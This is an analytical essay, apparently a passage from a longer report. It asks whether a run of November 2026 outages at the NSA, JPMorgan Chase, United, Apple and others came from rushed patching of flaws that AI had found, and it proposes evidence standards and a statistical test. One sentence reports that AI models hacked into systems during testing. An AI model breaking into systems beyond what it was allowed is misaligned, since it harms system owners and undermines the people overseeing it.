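Press reports, as summarized by Surfing Complexity, say the NSA was installing the PHP2Shell fix. The dates support this, since *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported the next batch of fixes two days after NSANet failed. The NSA could instead have been working around the flaw that became public on 23 October, which *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reported PHP was still preparing to fix on 19 November. But Clayton spoke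 of patching, and PHP2Shell was the flaw the NSA had publicly told everyone to patch. AI's part in finding PHP2Shell is documented, but the link between that flaw and the NSANet patch rests on press reports and a fairly safe inference.

### Was the NSA in a hurry?

On 21 October the NSA announced that the risks were serious enough to require "immediate patching" across US government departments and agencies. It recommended that organizations unable to update at once take their systems offline. The FBI joined the warning, according to *Critical flaws in ubiquitous website software draw urgent warning from NSA, FBI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The NSA's announcement set no deadline for agencies to finish patching.

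NSANet failed 27 days later, which is a long time for an emergency patch. The NSA may have started with servers that face the public internet, which its announcement emphasized, and left a closed network that outsiders can't easily reach until later. It may also have spent the time testing, or waiting for other software companies to update products that contain PHP. Any of these would fit the agency's description of the work as "scheduled routine maintenance".

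But 27 days could still be a rush for a classified network if such changes normally take several months. The NSA's usual schedule would settle this, but the agency hasn't disclosed it. In remarks that Kuo quotes, Senator Warner blamed organizations for pushing through "literally dozens of patches at a time", but the public accounts of the NSA outage mention only PHP.

Even if the NSA did hurry, AI-assisted attackers may not have been the reason. Fortune's headline described the work as a race against AI-powered hackers (Forlini 2026, in *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability*). The NSA said attackers were likely to use the flaws, but did not mention AI in its announcement.

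The leak was a simpler reason for haste. The flaws' identification numbers began to circulate online two days before the planned release, and the PHP project brought the release forward. *AI found the flaw. Hackers found the leak* (Simon and Roose, 2026) reports that hackers had "swooped in" by 24 October. Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the weakness. Skilled people have done this for decades. AI makes it faster, so it could have added to the pressure, but a leaked flaw this severe would have been urgent anyway.

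Only general statements support the claim about fear of AI. Anonymous sources gave accounts of what lawmakers heard, and Jeff Collins, who runs the technology company WanAware, told Forlini that anxiety about "the theoretical risk of a breach" was driving a rush to remove vulnerabilities. Neither Collins nor the anonymous sources described what the people responsible for NSANet were thinking, so applying the claim to this outage is an inference.

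To illustrate how much this weak step matters, suppose, with invented numbers, that someone is 95% sure a patch caused the outage. Assuming it did, they are 90% sure the patch fixed a flaw AI had helped to find. Assuming both, they are 40% sure that fear of AI-assisted attackers hurried the work. They should then be about 86% sure of the first two claims together (0.95 × 0.90), but only about 34% sure of all three (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.40).

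The NSA's work probably still counts as AI-driven patching, because such patching doesn't have to be hurried. The claim that the agency broke its own network while racing against AI-equipped hackers is much less certain.

### Urgent patches before AI

A skeptic can reply that none of this is new. Tzadik and colleagues themselves compare PHP2Shell to Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in software that encrypts internet traffic, and Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a record-keeping tool used in a huge number of programs. People found both flaws without language models, and organizations rushed to patch them.

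Urgent patches also broke systems before AI began finding flaws. In January 2018 Microsoft paused its fixes for Meltdown and Spectre, two processor flaws, for some computers with AMD chips because machines that installed them would no longer start. Clayton described a very similar failure at the NSA.

The reply is a good answer to anyone who treats a failed emergency patch as a sign that AI was involved. It also weakens the claim about the NSA's motives, because people rushed to patch dangerous flaws long before attackers had AI.

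It doesn't show that AI was irrelevant to this patch, which the NSA probably would not have been installing in November 2026 without AI. People noticed the PHP flaw in an ordinary audit but left it unfixed for about two years. After researchers using AI demonstrated an attack, a fix took ten weeks.

AI may have changed the date of the outage more than its likelihood, though. The network might have had the same outage later, because the flaw's location in PHP would have made a compatible fix hard to write whoever had found it.

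A slower fix might have been better. Tzadik and colleagues wrote that the October patch removed the problem "at its core", but Arghire reported that the November updates included a repair for an incomplete PHP2Shell fix. Organizations that had just patched PHP therefore had to patch it again, and again risk a system not restarting.

Precedents from before AI are also a poor guide to how often such patches arrive. Heartbleed and Log4Shell were seven years apart, while the PHP project fixed PHP2Shell and seven more critical flaws within about a month. The PHP security team had to sort through more than 100 invalid, duplicate or unreproducible reports after 1 July, and The PHP Foundation attributes the growing number of reports to AI-assisted research. More emergency patches would mean more outages like the NSA's, even if the risk per patch stayed the same.

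## JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and Apple: brief explanations, few details

JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and Apple each explained their outage in a sentence or two. Chase blamed a "software bug", Apple blamed an "internal update", and United said only that it had a "technology issue". The table covers much the same questions for these outages as for the NSA's.

| | Chase, 16 November | United, 16 November | Apple, 17 November |
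|---|---|---|---|
| Did the company name a triggering change? | No | No | Yes, an update |
| Did it say whether the change was a security patch? | No | No | No |
| Who has blamed patches for AI-found flaws? | Unnamed sources speaking about banks | Only people speaking about the whole week | Only people speaking about the whole week |

### A bug in Chase's own equipment

Chase's spokesman, Joe Evangelisti, blamed "a software bug in an on-premise hardware system", according to Bussewitz and Sweet's *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (2026). A company runs on-premises equipment itself instead of renting it from a cloud provider, so the failure seems to have begun inside Chase, where staff or contractors would normally decide when to install patches. The bug may have been in the built-in software of a device such as a storage unit. The device's manufacturer usually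 writes this software.

Evangelisti named the fault but not what triggered it. The bug may have been new or a latent defect like Microsoft's. The Monday timing fits either explanation. Banks often change their systems at weekends, so a bad change may not be exposed to heavy traffic until Monday, but that traffic could also have revealed an old defect in equipment that nobody had touched.

Thousands of people reported trouble reaching their Chase accounts, and some customers saw a message that certain services weren't available. Chase said customers "still have access to their accounts and funds", as Dina (2026) reported in *Chase blames a software bug for Monday's US online banking outages*. The customers' reports and the bank's statement could both be true if people could still pay by card or withdraw cash while parts of the website failed. The bank said transactions were back to normal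 by Monday evening, according to Free Press Journal's *JPMorgan Chase 'Resolves' Technical Outage That Delayed Customer Transactions*.

Customers of other banks noticed the problem because large banks constantly exchange payments, and a bottleneck at one can delay transactions at the rest (KIRO 7, *Glitch at JPMorgan Chase ripples across U.S. banking industry*, 2026). Many of the delayed payments went through Zelle, which normally moves money between people's bank accounts almost instantly. If a U.S. Bank customer sends $50 through Zelle to a friend at Chase and Chase's system is slow to accept it, the customer sees a stuck payment in the U.S. Bank app and may well report that U.S. Bank is down.

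The companies' statements fit this account. U.S. Bank said the outage had no direct impact on its systems, and Early Warning Services, which owns Zelle, said its network was fully operational. Evangelisti said other banks would have noticed slow transactions only when dealing with Chase. Bussewitz and Sweet add that Bank of America and Citigroup had no trouble with their own services.

Forlini, however, also lists outages at Bank of America and Wells Fargo that week. A single failure at Chase seems more likely than three at once, especially since the banks say that is what happened. But it doesn't explain everything, because a stuck payment shouldn't stop anyone from signing in to an account at another bank.

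On the day of the outage, Representative Maxine Waters, the top Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, urged banks to tell the public promptly what had gone wrong. In her statement, House Financial Services Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Maxine Waters Responds to Reports of Technical Disruptions* (2026), she also complained that the Trump administration had scaled back bank supervision.

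### Missing aircraft weights at United

United told customers on X that it had a "widespread system outage", according to Gooding and Miller's *United 'working hard' on widespread system outage days after FAA failure* (2026). One traveler waiting at a gate in Newark said the pilot had been more specific, blaming a problem with weight and balance calculations.

The Air Line Pilots Association, the union for United's pilots, wrote in a memo that pilots had lost crew communications and messaging and that United was having trouble giving departing flights their final weight (quoted in ABC News, *United Airlines briefly has 'systemwide' disruption to departing flights*, 2026).

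That number includes the weight of the fuel, baggage, cargo and passengers. Pilots enter it into software that checks whether the aircraft can take off safely from a given runway in the current weather. Steve Arroyo, a safety expert who used to fly for United, said in ABC News' *1.5-hour-long system outage forces United Airlines to delay departing flights* (2026) that the airline was right to hold its planes. Years ago, pilots did the calculation with pencil and paper and radioed in the results. Flights already in the air didn't need a takeoff weight, which may be why the outage didn't affect them.

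United fixed the problem about an hour and 40 minutes after pilots first reported it to air traffic controllers. The flight-tracking website FlightAware showed about 600 delayed United flights that evening, four times the newsletter's estimate of 150 held flights. But airlines were still recovering from Friday's ground stop, and more than 5,000 flights were delayed across the country, so many of the 600 delays probably had other causes.

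United said there was no indication of a cybersecurity problem, but it never named the system that had failed. It may have been Unimatic, which stores flight information and feeds it to other programs, including the one that calculates weight and balance. A Unimatic outage in August 2025 lasted hours and delayed more than 1,000 flights. Another Unimatic failure might explain why several pilot applications stopped at once. When the Associated Press asked whether Unimatic had failed again, United said it had no further information to provide.

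Delta had a similar problem six days later, on Sunday 22 November, when a fault in its weight and balance system delayed flights in and out of Atlanta, according to a report quoted in Tsai's *Apple and Other Outages* (2026). There is no evidence that the two airlines were patching the same flaw or using the same supplier, though either is possible. A simpler explanation is that these systems fail from time to time. Arroyo said he had seen problems with them before, and United's 2025 outage happened almost a year before Microsoft's first record batch of security fixes.

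United's quick recovery is weak evidence that a recent change caused its outage. Engineers can often undo a new update quickly, whereas Microsoft needed almost a day, partly because its defect was months old. But restarting a failed server can also be quick, and a server can fail without any change.

### Apple's unspecified update

Apple's status page listed the App Store, Apple Music and AppleCare (its support and repair service) as fully unavailable, according to EconoTimes' *Apple Says Internal Update Caused Nov. 17 Service Outage* (2026). People also had trouble signing in to iCloud and using Apple Pay. MacDailyNews' *Apple blames internal update for iCloud outage, denies cyberattack* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, adds that the outage disrupted Apple's retail operations and employee tools.

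ABC News quotes Apple as telling reporters that "an internal update caused some outages this morning". Apple also denied that there had been a cyberattack, according to Reuters' *Apple works to restore services after outage caused by internal update* (2026). CBS News' *Apple says some services remain disrupted after outages caused by internal update* (2026) noted that some services, including iCloud sign-in, were still down when Apple gave this explanation. Tsai, who writes about Apple software, says that services for developers took another five hours or so to return. These included notarization, Apple's check of Mac programs for malicious code, which Tsai jokes seems to go down every week.

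Of the three companies, only Apple said that a specific change caused its outage. The change was an update, and Apple did not say what it was for.

Even the word "internal" is unclear. EconoTimes takes it to mean that Apple made the update itself. That would make a patch from an outside supplier less likely, although Apple's engineers could have included a supplier's fix in their own update. "Internal" could also mean that the update was for systems inside the company that customers never see.

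One such system might be the sign-in system. Customers need it for iCloud and the App Store, and employees may need something similar for their tools. This is a guess, but if an update broke a sign-in system that many services share, that would explain how one update affected so many of them.

### Why "software bug" and "internal update" fit both explanations

Two hypothetical versions of Chase's Monday outage show the difficulty. In the first, an AI model finds a vulnerability in a storage device's software. The manufacturer writes a patch, and the bank installs it on Sunday night after one day of testing. The patch mishandles a rare type of payment, and by Monday morning thousands of payments are stuck. In the second, the manufacturer releases a routine update to make the device faster. The bank tests it for six weeks, but the update contains the same mistake, and payments get stuck the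 same way.

A spokesman could truthfully blame a "software bug" in both cases, and if the device had been Apple's, the company could also have truthfully blamed an "internal update" in both. Chase's phrase, "software bug", would also fit a third case, in which nobody installed anything and Monday's traffic exposed an old defect.

The phrases fit either explanation, so a sensible estimate has to start with how common each type of change is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company makes 1,000 changes a month and 300 of them are security patches. If all changes are equally risky, there is a 30% chance that a failed change was a patch. If hurried testing makes each patch twice as likely to fail, the chance rises to about 46% (600 ÷ 1,300). If AI also found the flaws behind two-thirds of the patches, the chance that the failed change was a patch for an AI-found flaw is about 31%.

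The real shares could be very different. But if they were close to these, it would be reasonable to suspect AI-driven patching in any failed update in November 2026, even though most of those failures would have had another cause.

Stanciuc cites a Wall Street Journal report that most of the organizations blamed system upgrades that had gone wrong. That describes four of the six fairly well, since Microsoft, the FAA, the NSA and Apple all mentioned some change to their systems. It doesn't describe Chase's or United's public statements.

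Kuo notes that Anthropic gave a few companies early access in April to a powerful model for finding bugs, and that three of them had outages in November. These three may have found more flaws than other companies and so had more to patch. But they also had about seven months to do it, which should have reduced the need to hurry. They are also large, so their outages were more likely to make the news.

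By contrast, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote, in a post that Tsai quotes, that the outages were unrelated and didn't seem to be "the result of AI". He made an exception for the NSA because the details will probably never come out. Tsai replied, "I'm not sure how he knows that", which is a fair objection. The exception is odd because officials have named the software that the NSA was patching, which is more than Chase, United or Apple has said about its own outage.

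Schneier also argues that much of the country's technology "just barely works". That may be true of all three companies, but it doesn't count against the patching explanation, because a fragile system is also more likely to break when someone patches it.

Fuller accounts were slow to appear. Soon after the outages, Surfing Complexity found no technical details on the three companies beyond their brief statements and the union's description. On 24 November, ABC News was still relying on the phrases "software bug" and "internal update". Tsai updated the Apple post that day and on 2 December, but neither update included a new explanation from Apple.

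The lack of detail is weak evidence for any explanation. US securities rules require listed companies to report a cyberattack within days of judging it serious, but they set no such deadline for a failed update. A company would have little reason to publish more, whether the cause was an embarrassing patch or an ordinary software error.

### Were the bankers talking about Chase?

Chase's public explanation and what Wall Street executives reportedly told members of Congress about patches could both be true, though they seem to conflict. A software bug could have caused the failure while someone was changing the system to patch a vulnerability.

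Customers wanted to know whether hackers had their money, and Evangelisti told them the problem was "not cyber-related", while lawmakers were trying to understand why so many systems had failed in one week. In Slashdot's extract from the Washington Sun story, Chase's public explanation follows the private one, and the Sun doesn't present it as a denial of it.

However, the private explanation may have been premature. Kuo says the Sun's story came out on Tuesday evening, about a day after Chase's payments returned to normal. By then an executive could have known what the engineers had installed, but perhaps not whether it caused the failure. Microsoft took eight days to publish its final report, and the FAA and L3Harris were still giving different explanations after more than two weeks.

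It is also possible that the executives weren't talking about Chase, since the accounts of the talks don't identify the banks that took part. An executive at another bank could have been describing pressure on staff there, or smaller failures that never made the news. Someone retelling the conversation might then have connected this to the week's best-known banking outage.

The main argument against this is that there may have been only one large banking outage. If Bussewitz and Sweet are right that the trouble was centered on Chase, anyone who discussed a specific failure that week was probably discussing Chase's. This makes the patching explanation more plausible for Chase than for United or Apple, where there is no comparable evidence of a patch.

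How much more plausible it becomes depends on who was speaking, because an executive at another bank would know about the pressure to patch but could only guess what had broken at Chase.

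## What evidence would settle the count

Chase, United and Apple could clear up much of the uncertainty about their outages by publishing a few internal records. But even full disclosure by all six operators wouldn't produce an agreed count, because an outage can "trace to" AI-driven patching in more than one sense.

### A strict standard and a loose one

Under a strict standard, an outage counts only if the change that triggered it was a patch for a flaw AI had found. Under a loose standard, it counts if pressure from AI-found flaws reduced the testing, staff or time given to the failed change, whatever its purpose.

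Suppose a parcel company's sorting system fails an hour after engineers update the software that prints its labels. The update, which is unrelated to security, adds a label size that the sorting machines can't read. The company normally tests such updates for ten days, but it tested this one for only two because its testers were busy with patches for flaws that AI models had found.

The strict standard excludes this outage because the update wasn't a security patch. The loose standard includes it because the patches took the testers away. If all six November outages had happened this way, the strict count would be zero and the loose count would be six. Changing the details of the story gives other results:

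| Purpose of the update | Testing | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| New label size | Two days, because testers were busy with patches for AI-found flaws | No | Yes |
| New label size | The usual ten days | No | No |
| Patch for an AI-found flaw | Two days, to beat attackers | Yes | Yes |
| Patch for an AI-found flaw | The usual ten days | Yes | No |

The outcome in the last row is possible because a company can take its time testing a patch and still break something. The NSA's outage may belong there. Its patch fixed a flaw that AI probably helped to expose, but nobody has shown that the agency hurried.

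People who argue about the outages often apply different standards. A headline that blames "AI-driven patches" suggests the strict standard. The congressional official whom Stanciuc quotes was closer to the loose one, saying that the models' discoveries increase "the urgency to patch right away".

The loose standard also requires evidence that the lost testing mattered. Suppose two days of testing would catch 30 out of 100 faults like the one in the label update, and ten days would catch those and 50 more. The longer test would then catch 50 of the 70 faults that the short test misses, so there is a 71% chance that the missing eight days would have caught a fault that slipped past the short test. The chance would be much lower for Microsoft's July defect, because the company's laboratory tests used the wrong machines and traffic.

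The strict standard also has a gap, because it considers only the triggering change. In Microsoft's outage, the closest thing to a triggering change was the Teams move, but the defect came from a fix made months earlier. If that fix had been a patch for a flaw found by AI, most people would want to count the outage, but the strict standard would exclude it. A better test would also consider the change that introduced the fault.

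"AI-found" also needs a definition. A developer noticed signs of one of the PHP flaws in 2024, and researchers using AI proved two years later that it was dangerous. If the finder is whoever noticed it first, the NSA's outage might not count. Crediting whoever made the patch urgent seems more sensible, since the patching explanation is about why organizations had so much to install.

### What the public knows about each outage

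In the table, "documented" means the operator, a named official or the pilots' union gave the information. "Reported" means it comes from unnamed sources or press accounts.

| Outage | Documented | Reported | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | A July fix contained a latent defect | No security patch | What the July fix was for |
| FAA | A new router flooded an old network | No security patch | Exactly why the router did it |
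| JPMorgan Chase | A software bug in the bank's own equipment | Bankers blamed patches, perhaps not Chase's | Whether a change set off the bug |
| United | Pilots' applications failed | No security patch | Which system failed, and why |
| NSA | Some systems didn't restart after patching | The patch was for PHP2Shell | Whether the agency hurried |
| Apple | An internal update caused the outage | No security patch | What the update was for |

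Lorin Hochstein, who writes Surfing Complexity, listed nine incidents and singled out the NSA's outage as the only one with explicit reporting of work on vulnerabilities. He knew about the reported talks with Congress at the time, but his distinction is sensible because the account of those talks was about the outages in general.

On this evidence, one of the six outages meets the strict standard, provided the NSA's patch was for PHP2Shell. New information about Chase, United and Apple could raise the count to four, and a surprising finding about Microsoft's July fix could raise it to five. Adding the FAA would take a very unexpected finding.

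None of the six clearly meets the loose standard. That standard covers more situations in principle, but the evidence for meeting it would be in test records and staff schedules, which operators rarely publish.

The count also depends on the list. In *Organized Money*, a podcast introduction for The American Prospect, Dayen (2026) lists Microsoft, Delta, Zelle, Allstate, Workday, JPMorgan and the FAA. That list leaves out the NSA, so its strict count is zero on current evidence. It also includes both Zelle and JPMorgan, which probably had the same outage. The strict count on Hochstein's list is one in nine. His additions include Workday, where services at a disaster recovery site unexpectedly wrote to the live databases, which doesn't sound like a failed patch.

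Vasant Dhar complained to ABC News on 24 November that nobody had fully explained anything and that the public was getting "little bits of information", in "dribs and drabs". The complaint was a little unfair to Microsoft, which had published its final report four days earlier, but fair to most of the others. Officials and L3Harris have since said much more about the ground stop.

### The records that would decide each case

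Engineers at large organizations normally open a change ticket before altering an important system. The ticket records what they want to change, why, who approved it and how to undo it. If the ticket for Apple's update gave a vulnerability as the reason, that would nearly be enough to meet the strict standard. If it gave "faster sign-in", that would be strong evidence that the update doesn't meet the standard. For Microsoft, the relevant ticket is from July, not November. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) reports that Charles Lamanna said AI "tooling" had not caused the outage, but his statement doesn't explain why Microsoft made the fix.

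The reasons on tickets can be vague. An engineer might write "routine maintenance" on the ticket for an urgent patch.

Deployment logs are harder to get wrong because software automatically records what it installs on each machine and when. If Chase had updated half of a group of identical devices on Sunday and only those devices failed on Monday, the update would be the likely cause. If both halves failed alike, the bug probably predated the update. The logs might also show that nobody had changed anything, which would rule out a recent patch as the cause.

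To learn whether AI found the flaw, an investigator would start with its CVE number, the public identifier for a known vulnerability. The public entry often credits the people who reported the flaw. It can also credit a tool but doesn't have to, so a researcher who used a language model may be listed by name alone, and the investigator might have to ask them. A flaw that a company found in its own systems may have no public entry, in which case only the company's security staff would know how they found it.

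The loose standard depends more on test and approval records. Two days of testing means little unless the company usually takes ten, so investigators would need records of similar changes from before the surge in patches. They would also need evidence of why the schedule changed. An emergency approval that mentioned AI-equipped attackers would be very strong evidence. Staff rosters could show whether a company had moved its testers to other work, as in the parcel example.

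A final post-incident report should bring all this together, though operators choose what goes into it. Hochstein describes a good example from eMudhra, an Indian company that issues the digital certificates browsers use to check websites. Its engineers apparently believed they had to meet a Google deadline in June 2025, but the secure devices they had ordered for their US site were late. They created the site's secret keys in India, planning to move them later. The devices came from different manufacturers, so the engineers wrote their own program for the transfer, and a bug in it cut a key down to a single byte.

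A spokesman could have truthfully blamed "a software bug", but from the full report, Hochstein could see that the deadline, the late delivery and the security rules together led the engineers to write the program. By his reading, the deadline may not have applied to eMudhra for another year, but it could still have put pressure on the engineers because they were acting on what they believed. Similarly, fear of attackers with AI could lead a bank to shorten its tests even if no attacker was interested in the bank.

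### Who could make the operators disclose them

The operators hold most of these records. L3Harris has many of the ground stop records, and the manufacturer of Chase's faulty equipment may know more about the bug than the bank does.

Congressional committees have the broadest reach because they can subpoena both companies and agencies, while regulators have narrower powers. A federal rule that took effect in 2022 required banks to notify their main regulator within 36 hours of a serious computer failure, and the regulators listed a failed upgrade as an example. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises Chase's main bank, may therefore already have an account of what happened. Its examiners can inspect a bank's internal records, but they normally keep what they learn confidential, so the public might never hear about it.

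The Securities and Exchange Commission could demand records from any of the listed companies if it suspected them of misleading investors. A false public statement about the cause might count as misleading, but a vague one like "internal update" probably wouldn't. The FAA regulates how airlines calculate takeoff weights and could ask United which system failed. Apple and Microsoft have no equivalent supervisor for their online services, so their records are more likely to come out through a congressional subpoena or a lawsuit.

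The Department of Transportation's inspector general, its internal watchdog, can subpoena documents from contractors and may soon do so over the ground stop. On 2 December Transportation Secretary Duffy told a Senate subcommittee that the contractor L3Harris had misconfigured the El Dorado router and had not monitored the network well enough, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026). Shortly afterward, the department asked its inspector general to investigate the company. Duffy's memo mentions possible "misrepresentations" about pre-deployment testing, installation quality and network monitoring. L3Harris welcomed the investigation but disputed Duffy's claim that it had not handed over network test logs.

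Those are the right records to ask for, but they concern the outage least likely to involve a security patch, so full disclosure would probably just confirm that the outage doesn't belong in the count. The NSA's inspector general could determine whether the agency rushed its PHP patch, which would be more useful to know, but the findings might stay classified.

Other committees have discussed the outages without investigating them closely. The House Homeland Security Committee had planned its 18 November hearing long before the failures (Giaritelli and Deese, 2026, *Cyber concerns and outages hijack worldwide threats hearing in Washington*). Officials there tied the disruptions to routine maintenance and patching (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious*), a phrase that could cover both the patching explanation and the skeptics' one. Director of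 National Intelligence Clayton invited more scrutiny, saying that the American people "should ask us these questions" (Gooding, 2026, *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing*).

A House Homeland Security Committee panel will hold a hearing on 10 December. Its advisory, listed on the committee's *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection* page, includes "Major IT Failures" among the subjects. The four witnesses in the committee's *Not If, But When* announcement come from two security companies, an industry coalition and a research institute. None represents any of the six operators, so the hearing is more likely to produce opinions than records. The committee has approached an operator directly before. In January, two days after Verizon's nationwide outage, committee chairman Andrew Garbarino asked the company for a briefing.

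*Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (Leiserson, 2026), presented to two House Oversight subcommittees, used a recent technology outage and three cyber incidents to illustrate the problems facing cybersecurity.

Democrats will control the committees from January. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that they plan to investigate AI companies, though mainly because AI models hacked into systems during testing. An AI company could tell the committees which flaws its models had found, but not what Chase installed that weekend.

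Nobody in the federal government has published an account that examines the outages together. The Cyber Safety Review Board might have been able to write one, because its charter defined serious incidents by the harm they did, which could include accidents. But the Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025, and Hanson reports that their seats are still empty. The board also had no subpoena power, and none of its three completed reviews was about an accidental outage.

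Lauren Zabierek, who used to work at the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, told Hanson that investigators study every plane crash thoroughly but that software has "no standing equivalent". She hopes Congress will give the Cyber Safety Review Board a permanent legal basis, which the Department of Homeland Security proposed in *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023).

Two bills would create a successor. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced one in September (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). Its five-member board could subpoena witnesses and study near misses. It would not assign legal blame, which might make companies more candid. But the bill is aimed at hacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure. Nobody has found such a hack behind any of the six outages, so Markey's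 board probably couldn't investigate them.

The ROOT CAUSE Act looks more promising. Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced it on 17 November, the day of the NSA and Apple outages. It would set up a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA to determine the "root causes" of incidents, which could include accidents. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* that lawmakers were also proposing closer coordination between CISA and technology providers. Both bills are in committee, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them if Congress doesn't pass them by 3 January.

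### Do security patches fail more often than other changes?

Records from the six operators could settle the six cases, but they couldn't show whether AI-driven patching is making outages more common. That would take data on many thousands of changes, including the great majority that caused no trouble.

The basic test compares security patches with other changes, before and after the rise in AI-found flaws. Here is an invented example that pools records from many companies over two periods of equal length:

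| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Security patches | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| Outages they caused | 100 (0.10%) | 1,000 (0.20%) |
| Other changes | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Outages they caused | 400 (0.10%) | 480 (0.12%) |

The failure rate for patches rose by 0.10 percentage points. Some of that may have nothing to do with patching, since other changes also became riskier, by 0.02 points. Statisticians subtract one rise from the other, a method called difference in differences:

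extra risk = (patches after − patches before) − (other changes after − other changes before)

The result is 0.08 percentage points, or 400 outages among the 500,000 patches. If the method's assumptions hold, the increase in risk per patch caused these outages. Patches may have become riskier because engineers hurried them.

Comparing failure rates misses the effect of volume. The later period had 400,000 extra patches, which at a failure rate of 0.12% would have caused 480 outages even if engineers had tested every patch as carefully as before. Adding the 400 outages from extra risk gives 880 of the later period's 1,480. If AI was responsible for all the extra patches and the extra risk, it caused about 59% of the outages, even though the failure rate for patches only doubled.

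The test needs a lot of data because failures are rare. Researchers would need about 23,500 patches from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 0.10% to 0.20% at the usual 5% significance level. A company that installs 300 a month would take six and a half years to collect that many. Twenty such companies would take about four months, but they would have to share records they normally keep private. A regulator or one of the proposed boards could collect the data more easily than an outside researcher.

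Researchers would also have to decide when the "before" period ended. Microsoft's first record batch came in July, but the pressure began earlier. In a 13 May letter to the national cyber director, lawmakers wrote that AI could find and exploit flaws on a scale that existing processes "are not equipped to handle" (Office of Rep. Latta, 2026). Comparing the second half of 2026 with the second half of 2025 would leave out April to June, which are hard to classify as before or after, and would include the rush before Thanksgiving in both periods.

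Public data on failed changes are very thin, but the ground stop provides one small example. Contractors had installed the same type of Juniper device on the FAA's network at least 68 times without problems before El Dorado, according to ABC News' *FAA leader to face Congress* (2026). One failure in 69 installations is a rate of about 1.4%, or about 2.9% if the troublesome router in Texas counts as a second failure in 70. With so few installations, one failure is compatible with a true rate anywhere from less than 0.1% to about 8%.

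The failure rate depends heavily on which installations count as similar. It would be far lower among the thousands of upgrades that L3Harris calls similar. One failure in 3,000, for example, is about 0.03%, roughly a fortieth of the rate for the Juniper devices. Earlier successes may not prove that an installation was safe. Hanson reports that the FAA has since switched off the function involved in the flood on more than 60 other routers, presumably because they could have caused a flood too. None of this shows how often security patches fail, since the work at El Dorado almost certainly wasn't a security patch.

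Even good data could produce a distorted comparison, because urgent patches often go into the deepest parts of a system, where any change is risky. Even with unlimited testing, they might fail more often than a minor change such as a new label size, so researchers would have to compare them with other changes to the same parts. Suppliers also bundle security fixes with ordinary improvements, so when a bundle fails, someone has to work out which change caused the failure.

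The systems are changing too. Experts quoted in International Business Times' *Cyber Experts Mostly Blame Interconnected Systems and AI 'Patching' For Outages* (2026) point to aging technology and the growing number of connections between systems. Rory Mir, in the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Outage Chaos*, blames overreliance on a few large cloud companies. Any of these could make each failed change do more damage, so more failures would count as "outages" under whatever threshold researchers choose. The subtraction removes this effect only if the effect raises the risk from patches and from other changes by the same amount.

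Patching may also cause failures in the comparison group. In the parcel company's outage, the failed update was an "other" change, but it failed because testers were busy with patches. If that happens often, both failure rates rise, the subtraction removes part of AI's effect, and the test understates the harm from patching.

AI-written code could bias the result the other way. If companies used language models to write more of their patches in the same months, more patches might fail because the code was worse, even if nobody had rushed the testing. To separate the effects of AI-written code and rushed testing, researchers would need to know who or what wrote each change and how long engineers had tested it.
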